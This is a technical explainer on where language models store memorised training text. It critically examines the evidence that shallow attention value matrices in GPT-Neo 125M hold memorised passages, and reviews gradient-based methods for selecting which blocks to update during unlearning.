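# Locating memorised text in transformer weights, and the case for shallow attention value matrices

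## What are weight blocks, and what counts as memorisation?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training to fit a large amount of text. Most of what a model learns from that text is general, such as grammar, common facts and style. But it can also continue some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Many researchers have tried to find which weights make this possible, in the hope that a developer could then remove a private or copyrighted passage by changing a small part of the network, without retraining the whole. A recurring claim is that the best place to intervene is in the attention value matrices of the shallow layers, which are the layers near the input.

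### Inside one transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every part of a transformer as adding to a shared running total, which suits questions about location.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The small open model GPT-Neo 125M uses 768 numbers per token, and the largest models use tens of thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-Neo 125M and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added, so information written early stays available until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the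 vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. It runs as a set of heads in parallel, each with four matrices of its own. Writing x_i for the residual stream at position i, a head computes a query, a key and a value for every token:

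q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

It then compares the query at position i with the keys at every position j up to i, and mixes the values accordingly:

A_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √d),  output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the head's vectors, often 64 or 128, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. (Elhage and colleagues leave out √d, which only rescales the scores.)

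Suppose a model has memorised the sentence "The brass otter sleeps under the ninth bridge" and has just read "ninth". W_Q turns the vector at "ninth" into a query, and W_K turns the vector at each earlier token into a key. If the key at "otter" matches the query best, "otter" gets most of the attention. W_V then determines which features of "otter" the head copies, and W_O writes them into the residual stream at "ninth", where later layers can use them to predict "bridge". A head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through their product, so observing the head's behaviour cannot by itself show that a memory is stored in one matrix rather than the other.

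The MLP works on each position separately. In older models it computes W_out f(W_in x), where W_in expands the vector x, usually fourfold, f is a simple non-linear function that damps some of the entries, and W_out returns the vector to its original length. Recent models mostly use three matrices, called gate, up and down, and compute W_down (f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Researchers who study MLPs often call the columns of the last matrix "value vectors", though these are unrelated to W_V.

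### How large is a block?

The word "block" can refer to units of different sizes. Elhage and colleagues use it for a whole layer and also for one head's slice of W_O. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, use "Transformer blocks" as another name for layers, but they score much smaller units. They divide each layer of GPT-Neo 125M into 50 components: four matrices for each of 12 heads, plus the two MLP matrices. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switch off entire heads. The unlearning method in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses larger blocks, which it transplants from one copy of a model into another, and freezes the remaining layers.

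Weight blocks vary widely in size. In GPT-Neo 125M, one head's slice of W_V holds about 49,000 weights, an MLP matrix about 2.4 million and a full layer about 7 million. "Changing one block is enough" could therefore refer to 0.04% of the model or to nearly 6% of it. The safest definition of a weight block is any group of weights that researchers score or update as one unit, and a result about a block means little unless the reader knows what that unit is. The meaning of "shallow" also depends on the model, since the first four layers make up a quarter of a 16-layer model and a twenty-fourth of GPT-3.

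### Memorisation as extraction

Researchers can't read a passage directly off a model's weights, so they test for memorisation by trying to make the model produce the passage. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of memorisation. A training string is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. It is discoverably memorised if the model produces it when prompted with the text that came before it in the training data. Studies of where memorised text is located generally use discoverable memorisation because they need a known list of passages.

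The test has three settings: the length of the prefix given to the model, the length of the continuation it must match, and the decoding rule. The usual rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so always gives the same output. Stoehr and colleagues use a 50-token prefix and require an exact match over the next 50 tokens. Of the 13,450 paragraphs they tried on GPT-Neo 125M, 442 passed. Work on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, mostly uses 32 tokens for both lengths. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro run the test at 16, 32 and 50 tokens, and the number of sequences that pass on GPT-2-XL falls from 5,590 at 16 tokens to 4,800 at 50.

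Fifty tokens is a cautious threshold. Nasr and colleagues looked for accidental overlaps between the training data and news articles written after it was collected, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that length.

An exact-match test is also brittle, since one wrong token turns a pass into a fail. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-ran sequences from the public list of what Pythia models have memorised, and 10–20% of the sequences failed. The researchers suspect that small numerical differences between computers caused the failures. If so, a drop of that size after an intervention on a block may not be due to the intervention, unless the experimenters first confirmed the starting count on their own machines.

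Greedy decoding also misses memorised text. In practice people sample from a model's probabilities, and a passage can be likely without being the greedy output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, so the standard test does not count the passage as memorised. Yet the exact continuation has a probability of 14.3%, about one attempt in seven, and including two close variants raises this to at least 35.8%. On Wikipedia text, allowing for small edits raised the share of extractable sequences in OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. This matters for removal because an update can pass the greedy test just by making a passage the second most likely output instead of the first.

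### Different kinds of memorised text

A software licence that appears thousands of times in the training data and a private letter that appears once can both pass the extraction test. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts Pythia's memorised sequences by the probable reason the model can reproduce them. Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data. Reconstruction covers simple patterns, such as a repeated phrase or a run of rising numbers, which a model could complete without having seen them. Recollection covers the rest, which is rare text. Recitation is the majority at every model size, but recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

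Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that recollection is a separate category. They trained image-recognition networks to distinguish the categories using Pythia's attention patterns, the A_ij of the formula above. On the worst-separated category, the networks scored only 64.7% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. They reached 89.0% with a simpler scheme of non-memorised, guessed and recalled sequences, where "guessed" means that much of the continuation follows from the prefix. The paper concludes that the memorisation of rarely seen text may be an illusion. However, attention patterns record only where heads attend, not what W_V copies or what the MLPs do with it, so this method could miss a difference located there. Even so, a search for memory that uses mostly guessable text may find the weights that complete patterns.

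A stricter definition would account for guessing directly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) presents a memorisation score equal to the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the same probability for models that never saw it. A counting sequence would score near zero, because both kinds of model complete it. Computing the score requires retraining, so extraction remains the working standard.

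It also matters when a model was trained on the text. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a passage may appear a handful of times among billions or trillions of other tokens. Fine-tuning is a shorter later phase on selected material, and experimenters often use it to plant text that they then try to remove. This is convenient because they know exactly what text they added and when, but the model learned it recently and may not store it in the same weights as text from pretraining. A model's failure to reproduce a text after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the text is gone. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that books memorised in pretraining can resurface after later fine-tuning.

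Much of the research on where models store information concerns facts, so it is weak evidence about where they store memorised passages. A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" can be worded in many ways, and a test for it has to accept them all, whereas a memorised passage is one particular string. Drawing on earlier work, Dentan and colleagues argue that a model's memory of a full paragraph depends on many triggers in the prefix and has no single point of storage of the kind one might look for with a fact.

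### How much do models memorise?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They slid a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

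p = Π_t Pr(z_t | z_1, …, z_(t−1))

They counted a window as extracted at p ≥ 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because over 50 tokens it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the procedure with Llama models on books published after those models' training data ended, and only boilerplate and popular quotations reached the threshold.

Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were extreme exceptions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the extracted windows cover about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and windows with at least an even chance of exact reproduction cover 43%. Starting from the first few words, the researchers got the model to generate the entire book almost verbatim. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, is below 0.4%. Across random sequences from Books3, the collection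 that contains both books, the rate is only about 0.6%, an average that hides cases like *Harry Potter*.

The amount of text a model reproduces also depends on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

The newest of these models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for later ones. The experiments on location are smaller in scale. Stoehr and colleagues use a model with 125 million parameters, while Eichin and colleagues and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro use models of up to 6.9 billion, and all of them test sequences of at most 100 tokens. It is not known whether a method that finds the weights behind one such sequence would scale to a whole novel in a 70-billion-parameter model.

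Courts have begun to consider what a model's weights contain. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, but an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training images.

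### Unlearning and its benchmarks

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The forget set S is the data to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Triantafillou and colleagues define the classic target as A(D∖S), the model that training procedure A would produce from dataset D without S. Retraining from scratch achieves this but takes too much compute for large models, so practical methods adjust the existing weights and aim for a close approximation.

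They call this goal untraining and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the forget set only illustrates. For example, if the forget set contains one copy of the software licence and thousands remain in the retain set, a perfectly untrained model still recites the licence. Removing the licence entirely requires unlearning in their sense, which goes beyond the classic definition.

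Most practical methods rely on gradients. Let L be the model's loss on a passage, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. L is low when these probabilities are high. The gradient of L with respect to a weight is the rate at which L changes as that weight changes. Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that lowers L. A simple unlearning method moves weights in the direction that raises L on the forget set, while a second term penalises changes on the retain set.

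Three benchmarks recur in this field. In TOFU, a model learns about invented authors by fine-tuning and must then lose the ability to answer questions about them. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter books, and one of its six measures compares the model's continuation of a passage with the original wording. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Only MUSE tests verbatim text directly, so success on the other two is no evidence that a method can remove a memorised passage.

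### Four meanings of "this block controls memorisation"

In the loosest sense, a passage is memorised in a block if the gradient there is large, meaning that a small change to the block's weights would change the loss on the passage a lot. Measuring this on a trained model takes little compute, and this kind of evidence first drew attention to a value matrix in layer 1 of GPT-Neo. But a large gradient is not in itself a sign of memorisation. Stoehr and colleagues found larger gradients overall for paragraphs the model had not memorised, because it predicts those badly.

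In a historical sense, a memory is located in a block if training wrote it there. At each training step, the change in loss on a passage is, to a close approximation, the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, summed over all weights. One can split that sum by block and add up each block's share over training. Eichin and colleagues use a version that makes the split exact for each update. Pythia's developers released only periodic snapshots, so Eichin and colleagues simulate one update at each snapshot rather than replaying the full history.

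Another sense is that recall depends on the block. A necessity test disables the block and checks whether recall disappears while other behaviour survives. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, chosen so that predictions on a set of Wikipedia articles would not suffer. The number of memorised sequences fell from 5,590 to 315 at the 16-token setting, and perplexity on the articles, a measure of error, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off 729 random heads cut the count further, to 140, but perplexity rose to 146.82, so the model recited less because it could hardly write at all. Even choosing the heads selectively removes 61% of them at once, so the test does not show that any particular head is necessary.

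A weight block can be updated heavily as a model memorises text without being needed specifically to recall that text. Eichin and colleagues found that a large part of the memorisation updates went to Pythia's input embeddings, the table of starting vectors, but when the top-ranked weights in that table were zeroed, ordinary predictions worsened in step with recall.

Saying that a memorised passage is located in a block can mean that changing that block alone is enough to remove it, which is the sense closest to a developer's needs. In a sufficiency test, researchers freeze every other weight, train the block to forget the passage, and check that the model no longer reproduces it but otherwise behaves as before.

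A small invented model shows how far the four can come apart. Let four blocks, each reduced to a single number, determine one word of a memorised passage, and let m be the margin by which the right word outscores its best rival. Greedy decoding recites the word whenever m is above zero:

m = n(w + 8g) + s − 1

Block N retrieves a clue from earlier in the passage. W and G each use the clue to raise the correct word's score, with G's contribution multiplied by a fixed factor of eight. S adds to the score directly. Before the model was trained on the passage, n was 1 and w, g and s were 0, so m was −1. Training raised w to 3 and g to 0.25, which raised m to 4.

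| Block | Value after training | Change in m per unit change in the block | Amount training added to m | m with the block set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| W | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Ranking the blocks by gradient puts G first, because of the amplification. Ranking them by their contribution during training puts W first, because it supplied three of the five points gained. Disabling the blocks one at a time puts N first, even though training on the passage never changed it, because either W or G is enough to produce the word when the other is disabled.

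For the sufficiency test, suppose that ordinary text relies on W and G but not on N. Stopping recall through W alone would mean pushing w from 3 to below −1, which would damage performance on ordinary text. An update to S can subtract 5 whenever this passage comes up and do nothing otherwise, so S passes the test although it took no part in recall. N passes too, since setting a block to zero is itself an update. Any block whose removal selectively stops recall therefore passes, but passing does not show that the memory was ever in the block. After the change to S, the numbers in N, W and G are unchanged, and returning s to zero brings the margin back to 4.

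## Where does the idea about shallow value matrices come from?

The idea comes from one experiment on one small model, GPT-Neo 125M. In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich scored every attention and MLP matrix in the model for its involvement in reciting training text. The value matrix of one attention head, in the second of the model's 12 layers, scored highest. They did not disable that matrix or retrain it on its own, so the idea depends heavily on what the high score means.

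### Choosing the paragraphs

GPT-Neo 125M was trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB collection of English text and code, so the researchers could compare the model's output with its training data. They scored each 100-token paragraph by how many of its last 50 tokens the model got right before its first mistake. The 442 paragraphs that scored 50 became the memorised set, and the 12,422 that scored 10 or less became the non-memorised set.

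The researchers had filtered out highly repetitive paragraphs and those with words such as "license" and "copyright", but plenty of boilerplate remained. The five memorised examples in the paper are two pieces of web-page code, two newsletter sign-up forms and a baseball trademark notice. In one of the forms, the 50-token prefix contains the phrase "three actions in your inbox every week", then later repeats the start of the same sentence and ends just before that phrase. A model could complete the sentence by copying the phrase from the prefix, without having memorised the form.

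Before examining the weights, the researchers replaced the prefix tokens one at a time with random ones. In the other sign-up form, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, cut the match from 50 tokens to 5. Most replacements had a smaller effect. On average, a single replacement reduced the match with the model's original continuation by 12 tokens for memorised paragraphs and 33 for non-memorised ones.

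### Scoring 600 components

The study's 50 components per layer, which are single-head slices of the attention matrices and whole MLP matrices, make 600 in all. The score of component c in layer l is the largest absolute gradient among its weights:

score(l, c) = max_d |∂L / ∂θ_(l,c,d)|

Here θ_(l,c,d) is the component's d-th weight, and L is the loss on the last 50 tokens of a paragraph. One extreme weight therefore determines the whole component's score, which can distort a ranking. Stoehr and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 memorised paragraphs, and separately over 50 non-memorised ones.

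The paper contradicts itself on what this showed. Memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorised ones according to the abstract, but lower absolute gradients there according to the caption of the gradient maps. The appendix's totals for each layer resolve the contradiction, and the table adds them up in groups of four layers.

| Layers | Non-memorised: total | Non-memorised: share | Memorised: total | Memorised: share |
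|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 10.64 | 20% | 4.08 | 42% |
| 4–7 | 23.72 | 45% | 3.61 | 37% |
| 8–11 | 18.65 | 35% | 2.02 | 21% |

The caption is right about absolute gradient size. Memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients in every layer, including layer 1, where the totals are 1.51 and 3.84. The abstract's claim holds only for the relative distribution. The gap between the two sets is smallest near the input, with a factor of 2.5 in layer 1 compared with 11 in layer 6 and 13 in layer 11. The first four layers' share of the gradient also rises with memorisation, from 20% for paragraphs with at most 10 matching tokens to 27%, 37% and then 42% for complete matches.

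This shift is the paper's best evidence that the shallow layers have a special role. If the model's confidence simply scaled all gradients down, the shares would stay the same. But memory stored near the input is only one possible explanation. The two sets also contain different kinds of text, and much of the shift comes from the middle layers. Layers 6 to 8 account for 52% of the total for non-memorised paragraphs and 28% for memorised ones, so one could equally describe the result as the loss of a peak there.

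The value matrix (W_V) of head 2 in layer 1 had the highest score for memorised paragraphs of any individual component. Heads and layers are numbered from zero, so this is the third head of the second layer.

### The contrastive objective

A weight with a large gradient on memorised text may matter just as much for all other text. To find weights specific to memorised paragraphs, Stoehr and colleagues adapted an objective from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). It combines a forgetting term with a preserving term, and training minimises the sum:

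C(θ) = −L(x_M; θ) + D_KL(x_NM; θ, θ_0)

In the first term, x_M is a memorised paragraph, and the minus sign means that lowering C raises the loss on that paragraph. In the second term, x_NM is a batch of non-memorised paragraphs and θ_0 is the original weights. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on that batch have moved from the original model's. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The researchers combined the gradients of C for 50 memorised paragraphs, leaving out the embeddings and the bias terms.

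The same value matrix ranked first again, and the paper stresses that the two rankings agree. However, they agree almost by construction. In the unmodified model θ equals θ_0, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero, and at a minimum the gradient is zero as well. That leaves

∇C(θ_0) = −∇L(x_M; θ_0)

The non-memorised paragraphs have no effect until the weights change, and the score uses absolute values, so the minus sign makes no difference. Scoring the original model with C therefore repeats the first measurement, and the matrix could rank first even if it were equally important for ordinary text.

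The 2023 study that supplied the objective is weak evidence that memorisation is confined to a single location. Its experiments traced memorisation to a few neurons scattered over many layers, and according to its discussion, unlearning particular layers may not make a network forget.

### Updating one weight in a thousand

Stoehr and colleagues then used C to change the model. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, froze the rest and took 10 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser. For comparison, they updated all the weights and a random 0.1% in separate runs. They report the mean number of matching tokens after each update. The ideal is 0 for memorised paragraphs and 50 for non-memorised ones, where 50 means that the model writes exactly what it wrote before.

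| Weights updated | Memorised (ideal 0) | Non-memorised (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.90 | 45.11 |
| Largest 0.1% by gradient | 26.75 | 45.84 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.80 | 44.86 |

Updating a thousandth of the weights worked as well as updating all of them. The forgetting was only partial, though, since the model still reproduced about 27 of the 50 tokens before its first error. The last column is also hard to interpret. The random update had almost no effect on memorised paragraphs, yet it disturbed the non-memorised ones slightly more than the other two updates did. Those continuations were also fragile in the prefix experiment, so perhaps almost any change to the model alters them.

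The selected weights also had a built-in advantage over the random ones. In its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever its gradient, so C drops by roughly the step size multiplied by the sum of the absolute gradients of the updated weights. The researchers selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, so no other set of that size has a larger sum. Some of the gap between 26.75 and 49.80 is therefore evidence that the gradients were computed correctly, but only weak evidence about where the memory is. A fairer comparison would have trained the random weights for longer or with larger steps.

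More importantly, the experiment selected individual weights from across the whole model, so it did not test the value matrix on its own. Based on the dimensions in the configuration file from EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-Neo, the attention and MLP matrices hold about 85 million weights, so the selected 0.1% came to about 85,000. One head's slice of W_V has 49,152. Even if all of those had been selected, about 42% of the selected weights would have been elsewhere. The paper does not report how many came from the slice, and the model may have forgotten mainly through changes in other components.

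In a second version of the experiment, the researchers tried to overwrite each memorised continuation with the alternative the model had produced from an altered prefix. Updating all the weights left 25.65 matching tokens, and updating the selected 0.1% left 33.65. The updates damaged non-memorised paragraphs more than in the first version, with scores of 37.57 and 38.67. The paper describes the two updates as equally effective, although the sparse one left eight more matching tokens.

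### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr and colleagues next looked at what head 2 in layer 1 does. When the model begins continuing the first sign-up form, this head attends to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while heads 3 to 11 of the same layer attend mostly to punctuation and common words such as "of". To test this pattern more widely, the researchers ranked the prefix tokens of each paragraph by how often they occur in the whole set of paragraphs, and added up the attention each rank received over 1,000 paragraphs. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97, the strongest preference for rare tokens of any head in the layer.

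They suggest that the model may compute a signature of a paragraph from its rare words and use it to look up the paragraph in memory. This would also explain why replacing a single distinctive word can disrupt an entire recitation. But under this hypothesis, head 2 helps to produce the signature, and the model could store the text elsewhere.

The correlation is also weak evidence about the value matrix. W_Q and W_K determine where a head attends, so the preference for rare words is a property of those two matrices, whereas the gradient ranking singled out W_V. The preference also isn't specific to memorised text, since only 442 paragraphs were memorised and most of the 1,000 therefore can't have been memorised.

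### Detecting a cue and storing a text

Suppose a model has memorised the invented sentence "The brass otter sleeps under the ninth bridge". A head in layer 1 detects the cue by copying the features of "otter" to the position of "ninth". An MLP in layer 9 stores the continuation, because it turns the combination of "otter" and "ninth" into a high score for "bridge". If a developer changes the head's W_V so that it no longer copies the features of "otter", the model stops reciting the sentence. But the MLP still links the combination to "bridge", and a different prompt or another head could supply the missing cue. Changing the MLP would remove that link. An exact-match test gives the same result for either change, since the model stops reciting the sentence both times.

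A head that only detects cues can still have a large gradient in W_V. Applying the chain rule to the formula for a head's output gives

∂L/∂W_V = Σ_j δ_j x_jᵀ,  with δ_j = Σ_i A_ij W_Oᵀ (∂L/∂output_i)

Here A_ij is the attention from position i to position j, and x_j is the residual stream at j. The gradient tends to be large when the head concentrates its attention on a few tokens and the later layers are sensitive to its output. W_V need not contain anything specific to the passage. In the example, it could copy the features of "otter" in the same way in every text that mentions an otter.

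Activation patching tests more directly whether a component matters. The experimenter runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies an internal result from one run into the other, and measures how the prediction changes. For each of 50 memorised paragraphs, Stoehr and colleagues found the prefix token whose replacement changed the continuation most. They then copied the query, key or value vectors at that token, one head at a time, between the original run and the altered one. By their own account, patching pointed to different components than the gradients had. The activation gradients at the same tokens also pointed elsewhere, to the queries and keys of layer 2. They nevertheless write that different methods converge on the value matrix of head 2, which is true of the gradient scores but not of patching.

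They patched in both directions, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats as two distinct experiments. Copying from the original run into the altered one shows which activations restore a behaviour, and copying the other way shows which ones break it. Patching a single head changed the loss by at most about 0.6 in the restoring direction and by less than about 0.1 in the breaking direction. One explanation is that several heads carry the cue, so any of them can help to restore recall but none is essential. Another is that the model is nearly certain of a memorised token to begin with, so a small disturbance barely changes the loss.

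A later study of the same model makes the distinction between cue and storage explicit. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched GPT-Neo 125M for circuits, small sets of connections between components that can reproduce a behaviour largely by themselves. They started from 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model had memorised and shortened each prefix until the model no longer quite followed the original. This let them study the start of a recitation separately from its continuation.

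A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, accounted for the start of a recitation. Disrupting it also stopped recitations already under way, reducing how often the model's top prediction matched the memorised token from 97% to 13% of cases. A circuit of 14 connections that accounted for continuing a recitation accounted much less well for starting one. Lasy and colleagues propose that a compact trigger controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text itself is spread through the model and harder to change. They interpret the 2024 results as evidence of this spread-out storage.

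The researchers have better evidence for the trigger than for the storage, which they did not look for directly. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages rather than with activations from carefully matched examples. The passages they print are formulaic biographies, many about athletes, so part of the trigger may be a mechanism for completing templates.

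An experiment in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a model can memorise a new text without changing its value matrices. The researchers froze all the attention weights of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and continued training it, inserting a new sequence once in every 10,000 examples. The model learned to recite 40 tokens of the sequence on average, about 80% as many as a model with no frozen weights. The existing attention heads must have supplied information that the other weights could use to recall the sequence. When the sequence was inserted only once in 50,000 examples, however, the model failed to memorise it, both when the attention weights were frozen and when only they could change. The experiment also doesn't show how much training would change the value matrices if they were not frozen.

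*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis for several models, that early layers prepare the features and routing for exact recall and later layers turn them into output. Noise disrupted the early layers most in that study, which fits the hypothesis but does not establish where the text is stored.

### How the claim grew

Stoehr and colleagues describe their findings more cautiously than many summaries do. Their abstract describes memorisation as spread across multiple layers and components, and they present the paper as a detailed study of one model. They also mention an ongoing debate about how much gradients explain, and warn that models trained to follow instructions may memorise quite differently.

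Dentan and colleagues accept the finding about head 2 but doubt that it applies to all memorised text. In their analysis of Pythia's attention patterns, the lower layers mattered mainly for passages that a model can largely predict from the prefix. The newsletter form that repeats its own opening is one such passage. For recalled passages, short-range attention in the upper layers mattered more.

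Other authors have given the result more weight than the experiments support. Lasy and colleagues write that the head plays a crucial role in memorisation. Eichin and colleagues found that disabling a single head sharply reduced recitation in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. They cite the GPT-Neo study as a precedent in which fine-tuning one attention head removed memorised text, but that 2024 study contains no such experiment, and its sparse update could change weights in any layer.

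## How do unlearning methods choose which blocks to update?

Like the GPT-Neo study, later unlearning methods use gradients to decide which weights to update, but most also try to avoid changing weights that matter for other text. The units they rank vary from a single weight to a group of four layers, and their scoring formulas differ, so two methods can select different parts of the same model for the same forget set.

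### The common procedure

Most of the methods follow these steps:

1. Score each weight or block on the forget set, usually by the size of its gradient.
2. Lower the scores of units that also matter for the retain set.
3. Select the units with the highest scores, up to a chosen number or share.
4. Freeze all the other weights.
5. Train the selected units to forget.
6. Measure what the model has forgotten and how well it still handles other text.

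Three training objectives are common in step 5. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The forget loss can rise without limit, so long training can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of forget-set text, and its updates shrink once that text is much less likely than it was under the original model. Preference optimisation (PO) trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with a refusal, such as "I don't know".

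The objective can affect the results more than the choice of weights does, so judging a selection rule requires runs that use the same objective and differ only in which weights they update.

### A worked example with four blocks

Suppose a developer wants to raise the loss on a passage (the forget loss) by 1.2 and may update only one of four blocks. For each block, let f and r be the lengths of the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. Moving the block's weights a distance ρ along the forget gradient raises the forget loss by about ρf and changes the retain loss by at most about ρr. Raising the forget loss by 1.2 therefore takes a distance of about 1.2/f, so the retain loss can rise by up to about 1.2r/f. The four blocks compare as follows, using invented gradients.

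| Block | f | r | f/r | Distance needed | Largest rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

Ranking blocks by the size of the forget gradient selects A, where the smallest change is enough to reach the target, while ranking by the ratio selects C, where updating limits the possible damage most. Block A might be a late layer that affects every prediction the model makes, and then its large gradient would have little to do with this passage.

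The ratio's estimate is less reliable for C than for A, because gradients describe the effect of small changes and C has to move six times as far. The ratio also ignores the angle φ between the two gradients. The retain loss changes by about ρr cos φ, so if cos φ is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for C, updating A raises the loss by 0.10 and updating C raises it by 0.135, which makes A the safer choice.

### Ranking whole layers

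Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, apply the ratio to layers. Their method, FOM-UL, gives layer ℓ the score

Sig(ℓ) = ‖∇_ℓ L_forget‖₂ / (‖∇_ℓ L_retain‖₂ + ε)

Here ∇_ℓ is the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, the double bars denote its length, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. FOM-UL computes the scores once, before training, and keeps the ranking fixed. Training starts with the layers whose scores pass a threshold, up to a maximum number. If the model still recites too much, FOM-UL adds the next layer in the ranking and trains again.

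The full method's objective has three terms, which raise the loss on the forget set, lower the loss on the retain set, and push the model's predictions on forget-set prompts away from those of the original model.

The table gives results on TOFU for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Overlap measures how closely the model's continuations match the text it should forget. Privacy leakage measures how much better an attacker can detect that a text was in the training data when given the unlearned model rather than one retrained without that text, so its ideal value is zero. LUNAR is another unlearning method, which redirects the model's internal activations. Overlap and retain-set performance are scored from 0 to 10.

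| Method | Overlap (lower is better) | Privacy leakage (ideal 0) | Retain-set performance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 |
| NPO on all layers | 2.06 | 6.94 | 2.36 |
| NPO on FOM-UL's layers | 1.58 | 2.66 | 2.34 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Full FOM-UL | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

The second and third rows are the fairest test of the selection rule because both use NPO. Choosing layers improved forgetting and reduced privacy leakage but did not improve performance on the retain set. Retain-set performance recovered to 2.90 only with the three-term objective, so the layer ranking does not explain that recovery.

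Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. The researchers also tested KnowUnDo, a benchmark for private and copyrighted material, and the news and book collections in MUSE. On all of these, the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B has the same scores as on TOFU, to two decimal places. Separate measurements on four datasets are unlikely to agree so closely, so the additional benchmarks add little support. The final overlap also doesn't meet the example stopping rule, which calls for a value below 0.05. It is 1.24 out of 10, or 0.124 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so the runs must have stopped for some other reason, such as reaching the limit on training time.

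It is also unclear how much of each selected layer FOM-UL changes. Ranjan and colleagues report training 7 million weights in Llama-2 7B, about 0.1% of the model. They explain that the method trains only some parts of each selected layer, but 7 million is less than half the 16.8 million weights in a single attention matrix, and a whole layer has about 202 million. We therefore can't tell from a layer's high rank which weights produced the forgetting.

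### Does the update survive rounding?

Developers often compress a finished model by quantising it, or rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. An 8-bit format allows 256 values and a 4-bit format only 16. Rounding can undo unlearning if a weight's old and new values round to the same number. Ranjan and colleagues argue that their method is more resistant to this because it makes larger changes in fewer places.

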